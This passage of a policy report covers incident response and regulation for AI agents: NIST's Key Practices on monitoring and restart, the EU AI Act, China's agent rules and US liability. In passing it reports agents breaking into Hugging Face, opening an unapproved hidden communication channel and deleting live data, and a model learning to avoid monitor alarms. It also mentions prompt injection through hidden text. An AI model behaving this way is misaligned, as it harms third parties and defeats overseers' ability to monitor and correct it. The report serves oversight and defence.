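| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Risk assessments, drills, a severity scale, a way for outsiders to report problems, independent auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Each agent has a defined scope, and the developer watches for activity outside it |
| Detect | 4. Checks on the monitors | The developer tests its monitors and keeps agents away from them |
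| Respond | 5. Evidence | The developer keeps models, test environments and tamper-resistant logs for the investigation |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Affected runs stop automatically, and similar agents pause |
| Recover | 7. Restart | Agents resume only after the developer has verified and strengthened containment |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | The developer notifies everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited |
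| Report | 9. Government | The developer meets its legal duties and shares further details voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Public | The developer publishes details where appropriate |

Developers should design their controls expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This goes further than the May guidance in which the Five Eyes countries asked organisations to assume only that agents may behave unexpectedly. The stronger assumption makes sense for a company that tests hacking ability with safeguards turned off, but designing for it would probably cost more than it is worth for an agent that matches invoices.

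The agencies also distrust automated monitoring. They want humans to verify the key facts of an incident, and models from outside the agent's own family to cross-check them. They also want developers to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor reading it. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, the agencies recommend using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, to check one another and compensate for hallucinations. A small developer with only one model would have to use competitors' models for this, and might have to show those competitors its confidential logs.

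Investigators need records of the actions that the controls blocked as well as those that went through. If the pump maker's agent tried three times to open the supplier register before it succeeded, the failed attempts show when the problem began. The agencies want time-stamped logs that let an investigator reconstruct what the agent did, which tools it called and what reasoning its model wrote out. The National Law Review warns that keeping this much data may conflict with a company's privacy obligations and data deletion schedules, and advises lawyers to resolve this before an incident.

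### Who signs off

A developer should carry out a structured risk assessment before starting a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. Work should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. This takes the decision away from the researchers running the test, who know it best but also want it to go ahead. It also makes it harder for executives to claim afterwards that nobody told them about the risk.

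One assessment can cover several runs. Requiring a separate one for each run would be unworkable for a company that does 141,000 of them. But an assessment can go out of date. If the developer gives its agents a new tool after run 500, what is running is no longer what the executives approved. A sensible company would record the model, tools and access that the approval covers, and seek approval again when any of them changes.

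Leadership approval is also a weak safeguard if executives have promised investors a release date. The agencies set no level of risk at which a company must stop, just as the earlier guidance sets no pass mark for testing. They advise developers to have independent outside auditors and evaluators assess their controls, monitoring and detection. An auditor's written objection would make it harder for executives to approve a dangerous run, at least if someone outside the company could later read it.

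### When an agent may resume

The conditions for restarting are the most concrete part of the Key Practices. According to the National Law Review's summary, the developer should do the following:

- rebuild the system from versions it has verified, including the model and the harness
- fix or report any vulnerability that the agent exploited
- confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms all work
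- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident
- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains, and write a report on the incident

In the register case, the pump maker would restore the register from a copy it trusts, remove the agent's permission to change it, and replay the recorded requests to see whether the harness now refuses them. Replaying the requests has an advantage over asking the agent to repeat the task, because the agent might act differently the second time. But if the harness refuses them, that proves only that the new controls stop the same sequence of actions. If the agent could also have reached the register through a spreadsheet import, the firm would need to test that route separately.

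The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery", which means that recovery from an incident should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to it nor make future bad behaviour harder to detect. If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the model may learn to avoid the forbidden action, or it may learn to take the action without triggering the alarm. The developer would see fewer alarms in both cases and could easily mistake the second result for the first.

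Restarting training unchanged is also risky. Lebanon24, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed their models' behaviour at Hugging Face to training that had rewarded it. If they are right, better containment alone would not remove the cause. The agencies are right to treat recovery as more than repairing the test environment, although developers still have few reliable ways to tell whether retraining has removed a behaviour or hidden it.

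### Telling victims, government and the public

Developers should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including companies the agent only passed through, which might otherwise never find out. They should also give the victims' own investigators timelines and transcripts of what the agent did, and share lessons with the other companies involved, such as the providers of the model and the computing infrastructure.

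The agencies say a developer must first meet any existing legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement. It should then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI at NIST and to the NSA's security centre. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without approval and why, because a list of compromised systems wouldn't help another developer prevent the same behaviour.

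NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, makes a related distinction between incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority, and information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society so that all of them can learn. The voluntary reports to CAISSI go to a government body but otherwise resemble information sharing, since developers decide whether to send them.

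The last practice asks developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". A company may have good reasons to wait, such as an unfixed vulnerability. But the wording sets no deadline, so a company can also wait until public attention has moved on. A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Parnes counts 84 days in the Australian case, which is 28 times as long, although a legal deadline might run from a different starting point.

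How a company classifies an event can affect whether it becomes public. According to a vendor's comment in Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, OpenAI at first treated one incident as a case of model misalignment rather than a security incident. Agents had set up a lasting, unapproved communication channel, and the event became public only when researchers published their findings. The vendor has products to sell, but its comment describes a gap that the new definition could close. Under the Key Practices, a control incident is reportable whether the company's security team or its alignment researchers find it.

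Organisations can learn more easily from each other's reports if the reports are also comparable. The article in Eurasia Review proposes a common record that states the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained the incident, and the effects. Such a record could be short enough for a firm like the pump maker to fill in, and a British institute could compare it with one from a US developer. It would need to leave out customer data and the details of unfixed vulnerabilities, or few companies would share it.

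### What the victims get

Under Practice 8, developers should notify the victims of agents and give them transcripts, which partly addresses Parnes's complaint that the agencies left victims out. But this helps a victim only after the developer has noticed the incident and traced it. In July, Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did, and none of the ten practices covers how an organisation in that position can recognise an agent, which developer to contact or what evidence to demand.

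How NIST gathered comments may have contributed to this. Members of Task Group 8, an expert group in its industry consortium, gave feedback on the practices. MeriTalk describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. Its members know the problem well, but they are more likely to run an agent than to find someone else's in their systems.

Parnes also complains that the document neglects identity records, which show the account and credentials behind each action. These records matter because a victim and a developer see different parts of an incident. The victim's logs might show that someone used a certain key at 3:14 a.m., when the developer's logs might show thousands of agents at work. Unless the developer has recorded which agent held which key, neither company can easily link the key to an agent.

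The BeyondTrust article reaches nearly the opposite verdict on the same document. It considers the advice on identity the strongest, although the agencies seldom use the word. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The agencies tell developers to revoke any credentials an agent has accessed, and they refer to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. That covers a developer's own response, but a victim also needs a record of who used what, in a form that an outside investigator can check. Both companies sell products or services for this kind of work, so their focus on identity isn't surprising.

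A leak at OpenCode shows why the point still matters. In October, the company told some users of its hosted service that their access keys to outside AI providers had leaked. It said the leak affected 1.4% of users. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key could cancel it, at the request of an account holder who might not have known about the leak. The BeyondTrust article suggests that organisations measure how quickly they can list every credential an agent can use, and whether they can tell the user's actions from the agent's. The pump maker could try this in an afternoon, and failing to produce the list would reveal a problem before an attacker or an agent found it.

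### NIST's plan for its main incident guide

The Key Practices cover only a small part of what can go wrong with AI systems. In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621, which summarises a 14 May workshop on AI incidents and sets out the agency's next steps. More than 400 people took part. CAISI had invited incident responders and critical infrastructure operators as well as AI developers, so the workshop drew on a wider group than Task Group 8.

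Participants identified several ways ordinary incident response falls short for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Conventional monitoring may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that can also act through connected services, so responders need to revoke its permissions wherever it holds them. Incidents are also hard to reproduce. NIST concludes that traditional procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI.

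Participants were also concerned about contracts, because other companies often hold the evidence. The pump maker's model provider, cloud host and software reseller may each have part of the log. If the contracts give the firm no right to see those records, it can investigate only its own computers. Participants wanted contracts to cover incident notification, access to evidence and audits. A small firm has little power to negotiate such terms with a large AI company, but a government that buys from the same company could demand them for everyone.

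NIST plans to revise Special Publication 800-61, its standard guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The split follows two categories that *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed at the workshop. "AI under attack" covers incidents in which the AI system is the target, such as prompt injection. An "AI-induced incident" is one that the system causes, for example through hallucination or specification gaming.

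Control incidents only partly fit this scheme. Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an AI-induced incident requires that the system caused harm, and they suggest limiting the harms to areas such as national security and public safety. This would exclude the case of the agent that failed to persuade the open-source maintainer, along with most losses at a pump maker. A firm whose agent leaves its task during ordinary use would therefore find little about such incidents in a narrow Part B, and the Key Practices are mainly for training and evaluation. NIST could fill this gap by extending the definition of a control incident to agents in use, whether or not they cause harm.

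NIST also plans to look at its guidance on logs and on sharing information about threats. Workshop participants noted that the prompts, outputs and tool records an investigator needs may contain sensitive information. For instance, the log of an agent that processes invoices would hold every supplier's prices and bank details. The firm could encrypt the full log, keep it for a limited time and let only investigators open it, but the log would still be a new target for thieves.

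None of this has a deadline. NIST issued the guide in 2004 and revised it in 2012 and 2025, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). It finished the latest revision in April, only a year before the workshop (NIST, 2025). If NIST keeps to its usual pace, companies will rely on the current guide for some time.

### Japan's broader definition

Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute had published its own document on AI incidents in January 2026, which Raunak and Cihon named at the workshop as an existing resource. Its premise is that "incidents are inevitable" and that organisations should prepare to limit the damage. Unlike the Key Practices, it is for organisations that use AI in their business, including small ones where the same people handle security and AI.

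It defines an AI incident as an event in which a system's behaviour departs from ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways and exceeds the risk an organisation or society is willing to accept. An event can qualify whatever its cause, even if people don't know at first that AI was involved. The table shows how the cases described above would probably be classified under each definition.

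| Event | Key Practices | Raunak and Cihon's categories | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text leads to a payment to a thief | Not a control incident, since an adversary directed it | AI under attack | AI incident |
| An agent adds a supplier after a technician's error | Control incident | AI-induced, if it caused harm | AI incident, if beyond the firm's tolerance |
| PocketOS's agent deletes live data | Probably a control incident | AI-induced | AI incident |
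| A false stock figure leads to surplus valves | Not a control incident | AI-induced | AI incident, if beyond the firm's tolerance |

Japan's definition suits a firm that needs to know when to start responding, because the firm doesn't have to establish the cause first. But it is too vague for comparing reports, because the same loss could count as an incident at one firm and not at another with a different tolerance for risk.

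The Japan AI Safety Institute judges an organisation's readiness on two scales. Observability is how far people can see what the system is doing and why, and controllability is how far they can limit the damage. If the pump maker can watch its agent's every step but can't block payments, it can recognise an incident but can't intervene. With an off switch but no useful logs, it will have to stop all payments because it can't tell which ones are wrong. The institute worries about this kind of excessive shutdown and wants firms to be able to isolate only the faulty part.

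The US agencies instead want affected runs to stop automatically and similar agents to pause. The advice differs largely because it is meant for different readers. A developer that pauses a test loses time, while a hospital or bank that switches off its systems may harm the people who depend on them. For the pump maker, Japan's approach is more practical, provided the company errs on the side of stopping payments, which can usually wait a day.

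The institute is less convincing when it argues that fixed responses fail partly because AI updates itself and evolves during operation. In most of today's agents, the model stays the same until its developer replaces it, although the agent's memory, tools and data can change daily. The institute also proposes using AI to infer the causes of an incident and judge its scope. The US agencies allow models to help with such work but want people to verify the key facts, which is safer while models still make up plausible explanations.

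## Which requirements are legally binding

The three main documents on agents (the Singapore framework, the Five Eyes guidance and the Key Practices) are not laws. A company commits no offence by ignoring them, but it may lose a contract or a lawsuit as a result. Ordinary law applies to its agent either way.

| Kind of force | Example | What a firm risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | The Singapore framework on the day IMDA published it | Nothing directly |
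| Guidance that others treat as the standard of care | The Five Eyes guidance as evidence in a lawsuit | A court, regulator or buyer may decide that the firm was careless |
| General law | Contract, negligence and data-protection law | Damages or fines, as with any other software |
| Rules written for agents | China's November 2026 notice on devices with preinstalled agents | The device may not get its licence |

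The standard of care is the level of care that a court expects from a reasonable firm in the same position.

The issuers do not present these documents as legally binding. The NSA says organisations "are encouraged to review this guidance" from the Five Eyes, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance*. NIST and its partners state that the Key Practices are not legal or compliance guidance. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* describes compliance with the framework as voluntary but adds that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. That accountability comes from Singapore's ordinary law and would exist without the framework.

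### How voluntary guidance gains force

A contract is the quickest way to make guidance binding. The Five Eyes agencies only recommended giving an agent its own identity and credentials that expire after each task. But if the pump maker's contract requires both, a vendor that uses the finance director's login has broken the contract. Copying specific measures into the contract works better than a general promise to "follow the Five Eyes guidance", because that document mixes firm limits with suggestions.

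Governments can do the same when they buy goods and services. US defence contracts already require suppliers that handle sensitive information to follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements that would not otherwise bind a private company. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle claims that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in its contracts with the Pentagon and NASA. A future contract could also require suppliers to follow the Key Practices.

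Negligence claims are slower and less predictable. The injured party has to show that the firm owed it a duty, fell below the standard of care, and caused a loss by doing so. Precautions that security agencies published before the accident are useful evidence of what a reasonable firm would have done. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No law required radios, and most tug owners didn't provide them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So an operator that leaves a permanent payment key in a log could not escape liability just by showing that its competitors do the same.

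The National Law Review predicts that the Key Practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and requests for evidence. This is plausible for companies that train powerful models, but much less so for the pump maker, whose lawyers could point out that the practices are mainly for AI developers.

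The Five Eyes guidance is a bigger legal risk for ordinary operators. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents. The guidance also addresses operators directly. If the pump maker's agent paid a thief, the bank or an angry shareholder could quote the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks against the firm, and the firm would point to the softer wording in the document's conclusion.

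Following guidance can also protect a firm. Ohio gives companies a defence against certain data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A firm can use its compliance as evidence of care without such a law, but Ohio's approach gives it more certainty.

EU data-protection law requires "appropriate" security for personal data, and Singapore's requires "reasonable" arrangements. Neither law mentions agents, so regulators too may well consult their national cyber agency's recommendations when deciding whether an agent's access was reasonable.

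### Who answers for what software does

Companies have already tried to blame their software, with little success. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has similarly barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured party still has to prove the rest of its case, including that the company did something wrong.

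What an agent "knew" is harder to handle. In 2020, Singapore's highest court decided *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they were a mistake. Because the programs did exactly what their code specified, the court looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the code, and ruled against the exchange. That method suits the fixed payment script, because a programmer wrote every branch, but not the invoice agent, because nobody wrote the step in which it emailed a supplier about missing valves.

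Criminal law on hacking usually depends on intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Such a rule would make it difficult to convict someone like Andrew, who only asked whether his agent could move him up a gym's waiting list. The stranger who lost her place would have to rely on civil law, and her loss would be too small to justify paying a lawyer.

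Rajah & Tann, a Singapore law firm, says that how to divide liability for autonomous agents' actions remains an open question. Courts have shown little interest in treating software as a person, so one or more of the companies involved will have to pay. The difficulty is mostly in deciding how to share the loss.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding law across the EU, but it has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) and will usually also count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, put this more loosely in April 2026, saying the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The Commission describes its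 thinking on agents as preliminary.

The Act places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. Suppose the pump maker buys its invoice agent from a small software firm, which built it from a large company's model, another firm's harness, and connectors from the internet. The large company is the provider of the model, the small firm is the provider of the system, and the pump maker is the deployer. If the pump maker had assembled the agent itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

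These roles fit the companies at either end of the chain, but not those in the middle. The firm that made the harness is neither a provider nor a deployer of this agent, although its software controls which actions go through. The Act requires a written agreement between a provider and its component suppliers only if the system is high-risk, and it exempts most suppliers of free, open-source components. The people who wrote the connectors would probably have no obligations.

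Most of the Act's duties on systems depend on whether the system is high-risk. The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and listed uses in eight sensitive areas, such as employment and law enforcement. Matching invoices is not a listed use. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements including risk management, logs and human oversight. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

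The pump maker's vendor does have one duty, which is to design the agent so that people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied to providers of systems that interact with people since 2 August 2026, as SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains. The agent's email about the missing valves should therefore make clear that an AI system wrote it, unless this is obvious. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Commission's guidance names agents as an example of systems covered by the duty, which doesn't apply to an agent that deals only with another machine. An agent often can't tell whether a clerk or another agent will read its email, so it is safest to include a notice in every message.

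General assistants are the hardest systems to classify, because high-risk status depends on the purpose the provider intended. A provider may offer an assistant for office work, and a manager may then ask it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A single request could therefore make the manager's employer the provider of a high-risk hiring system, with a duty to supply technical documentation for a model whose inner workings it has never seen.

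The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) block two ways to avoid the high-risk classification. The first is adding human involvement, which has no effect on the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. An employer can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve each rejection. The second is dividing a system so that no single module appears to make the decision, which the blog p4sc4l notes the drafters anticipated. This matters for agents because dividing work between a reader, a planner and an actuator is also good security practice. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

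The Commission also intends to issue guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on "substantial modification", according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. These could help providers of agents more than the classification guidelines. A substantial change to a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. An agent can quickly acquire a new tool or a new model, and its provider needs to know when such a change counts as substantial.

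The Act also affects agents through its rules for models. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk", and the model's autonomy and access to tools can be decisive. The provider must then assess and manage the model's risks, including those from its use in agents. This duty falls on a company with the staff to carry it out, but it does little to show whether a particular customer has given its agent too much access.

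### What the 2026 delay changes

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties for listed uses, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

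An employer whose agent screens applicants therefore has 16 more months before the Act's requirements for logs and human oversight apply. The Commission explains that high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only after a significant change in design, except for systems for public authorities, which have a later deadline. A vendor that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could avoid the rules until it makes such a change. Agents change often, so few could avoid the rules for long, but vendors would have a reason to describe every update as minor.

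The delay does not affect other parts of the Act. The bans on harmful manipulation and certain other practices have applied since February 2025, the duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI since August 2026. Data-protection law also applies to a hiring agent, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

### China's rules on agents

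China has gone further than the EU in writing rules for agents by name, although its best-known document is mostly policy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued "Implementation Opinions" on agents on 8 May 2026. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official names the risks as leaks of private data, unauthorised operations and loss of control. The ministries are promoting agents as well as restraining them, and the official also cites the government's target of over 70% adoption for agents and similar applications by 2027.

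Under the tiers set out in the Opinions, sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filings with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. The authorities also plan a national platform that gives agents digital identities. Calling the Opinions "regulations" overstates their legal force. Chinese authorities use "opinions" to set policy and assign tasks to officials, and a company generally becomes bound only when an official body turns a task into a standard, a licence condition or a law.

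One task was to strengthen industry self-discipline. On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, published a pact with eight commitments, according to ITHome's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that they promised risk assessments, monitoring and an emergency cut-off for agents that behave abnormally, and final control for users over important matters. The pact is voluntary, but companies that answer to the ministries behind it have more reason to comply than most signatories of voluntary pacts.

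The industry ministry's notice, published two days later, has real force. It covers phones, tablets, wearables and other telecom devices with a preinstalled agent. Such devices need a licence before they can connect to China's public networks, and the ministry has now added agents to the tests for that licence. ITHome sets out the main requirements:

- The manufacturer must have the agent's compatibility with the device verified, and the device must undergo an assessment of fraud risks.
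- The agent should carry a unique identity code based on national standards.
- Before sending an agent upgrade to devices already in use, the manufacturer must file a plan with the ministry. It must then report on the upgrade, and may formally offer the service only after an expert review.
- App developers declare by electronic signature whether agents may operate their apps. Without that consent, an agent may not force its way in.
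- App stores must deal with agents that haven't completed verification, for example by removing them.

The rule on consent gives third parties protection that Western guidance mostly leaves voluntary. If the rule applied to a gym's booking app, a member's phone agent could not use the app unless the gym's supplier agreed. But the rule would also let the owner of a dominant app block every assistant except its own.

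The notice does not cover the pump maker's agent, which runs on a company server. According to Yesky, a Chinese technology site, the ministry explained that the notice applies to devices with agents already installed. This limit makes sense for enforcement, because the ministry already controls the licences, but it leaves out the office agents that handle payments and databases.

Another set of Chinese rules covers human-like interactive services rather than agents in this report's sense. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed their "AI agent" functions that day, according to Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*. Users who objected spoke of long-term companionship, so these functions were apparently chatbots with personalities rather than programs that carry out tasks such as paying invoices.

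China has also applied general law to an agent company. In April, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* takes this as a sign that Beijing considers agents strategically sensitive. It also reports that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI laws, which could eventually turn more of the Opinions into binding rules.

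### US state laws and the White House accord

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

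The California law can make voluntary guidance legally binding in an unusual way. A developer must explain in its framework how it incorporates national standards and accepted best practices, and it can be fined for not following that framework. For example, if a company includes the Key Practices' conditions for restarting an agent in its framework, it must meet them. Cautious companies might therefore commit to as little as possible.

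The law sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so whether a similar event had to be reported would depend largely on the deception provision. Most of what the Key Practices call control incidents would fall below the threshold. The law requires reports to the state, but not to the company whose systems the agent entered.

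Federal commitments are weaker. In the accord they signed with the White House in September 2026, six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a company that advertised outside audits it never commissioned. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters the day after the signing that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation can force a company to hand over records, but it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

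### A deleted purchasing database

Suppose a six-person firm sells the pump maker an agent that runs on a large company's model and tidies the pump maker's purchasing system. While merging duplicate entries, the agent deletes 9,000 records. The pump maker spends $20,000 restoring them and loses another $40,000 because production stops for two days. No attacker was involved, but a technician at the pump maker had given the agent permission to delete records when the manual specified only permission to edit them.

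The split of the loss would probably depend mostly on the contracts. Suppose the small firm limited its liability to a year's fees, $24,000, and the model company limited its own to the $3,000 the small firm paid it last year. If the courts enforce both limits and both suppliers pay in full, the pump maker bears $36,000 of the loss, the small firm $21,000 and the model company $3,000. Even if a court blamed the technician for a third of the loss, reducing the pump maker's claim to $40,000, the small firm would still owe it $24,000.

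| Law | Model company | Small firm | Pump maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | What it promised the small firm | Contract damages, with the framework as possible evidence of carelessness | Data-protection duties if the records held personal data |
| EU | Technical documentation for the small firm | Contract damages, but no high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
| China | What it promised the small firm | Damages for breach of contract or fault; the November notice doesn't apply | No duty under the November notice |
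| US | Contract terms; no incident report in California, since the loss is far too small | Contract damages; in California, no defence that the AI acted autonomously | Must show breach or negligence |

The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't help the pump maker either, because only individuals can claim and the rules exclude property and data used for business. For products sold after 9 December 2026, the rules treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects even without proof of negligence. If a similar agent wiped a family's photographs, the family might have a claim against the small firm and, if the model was defective, against the model company too.

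If the agent had instead harmed an outsider, for example by overloading a supplier's ordering website, the supplier could in theory recover all its losses from the small firm or the pump maker, because it never agreed to any limit on liability. But it would have to find out whose agent was responsible and prove negligence, and many US courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. A six-person firm might also go bankrupt before paying.

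### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

Governments can publish voluntary guidance quickly. NIST and its partners published the Key Practices three months after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, and IMDA revised its framework within four months of launching it. By contrast, the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring will start 40 months after the Act came into force in August 2024. If legislators had fixed the details of agent security in 2024, they would have written them before most of today's agents existed.

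Binding rules can also delay security fixes. The November notice requires a filing before an agent is upgraded and a review afterward. If a phone maker in China finds that hidden text on web pages can hijack its agent, it has to upgrade the agent to fix the problem. Users may stay exposed while officials read the filing, unless the ministry makes an exception for urgent fixes.

Voluntary guidance is weak because a firm pays for safeguards that partly protect other people. Suppose stricter limits on an agent cost $30,000 a year and prevent expected losses of $10,000 to the firm and $40,000 to outsiders. The limits are worth having because they prevent $50,000 in total losses, but adopting them would leave the firm $20,000 worse off. Parnes estimates in TechRadar that about half of the incidents AI developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. If he is roughly right,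 such costs to others are common.

Supporters of voluntary guidance can answer that liability corrects this, because a firm that has to compensate outsiders will count their losses as its own. Liability does this only if victims learn what happened, identify the agent's operator and collect the money. Parnes describes long delays in notifying victims, which suggests that they often don't learn what happened, and the limits in commercial contracts make it harder for them to collect.

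The case for legal requirements is strongest for two duties: notifying victims promptly, and keeping records that link each credential to an agent and its operator. Both help liability law work, and they are unlikely to go out of date because legislators can write them without knowing how next year's agents will work. Methods for filtering hostile text or deciding when an agent needs human approval change too quickly for a statute, but agencies can keep revising their advice on them.
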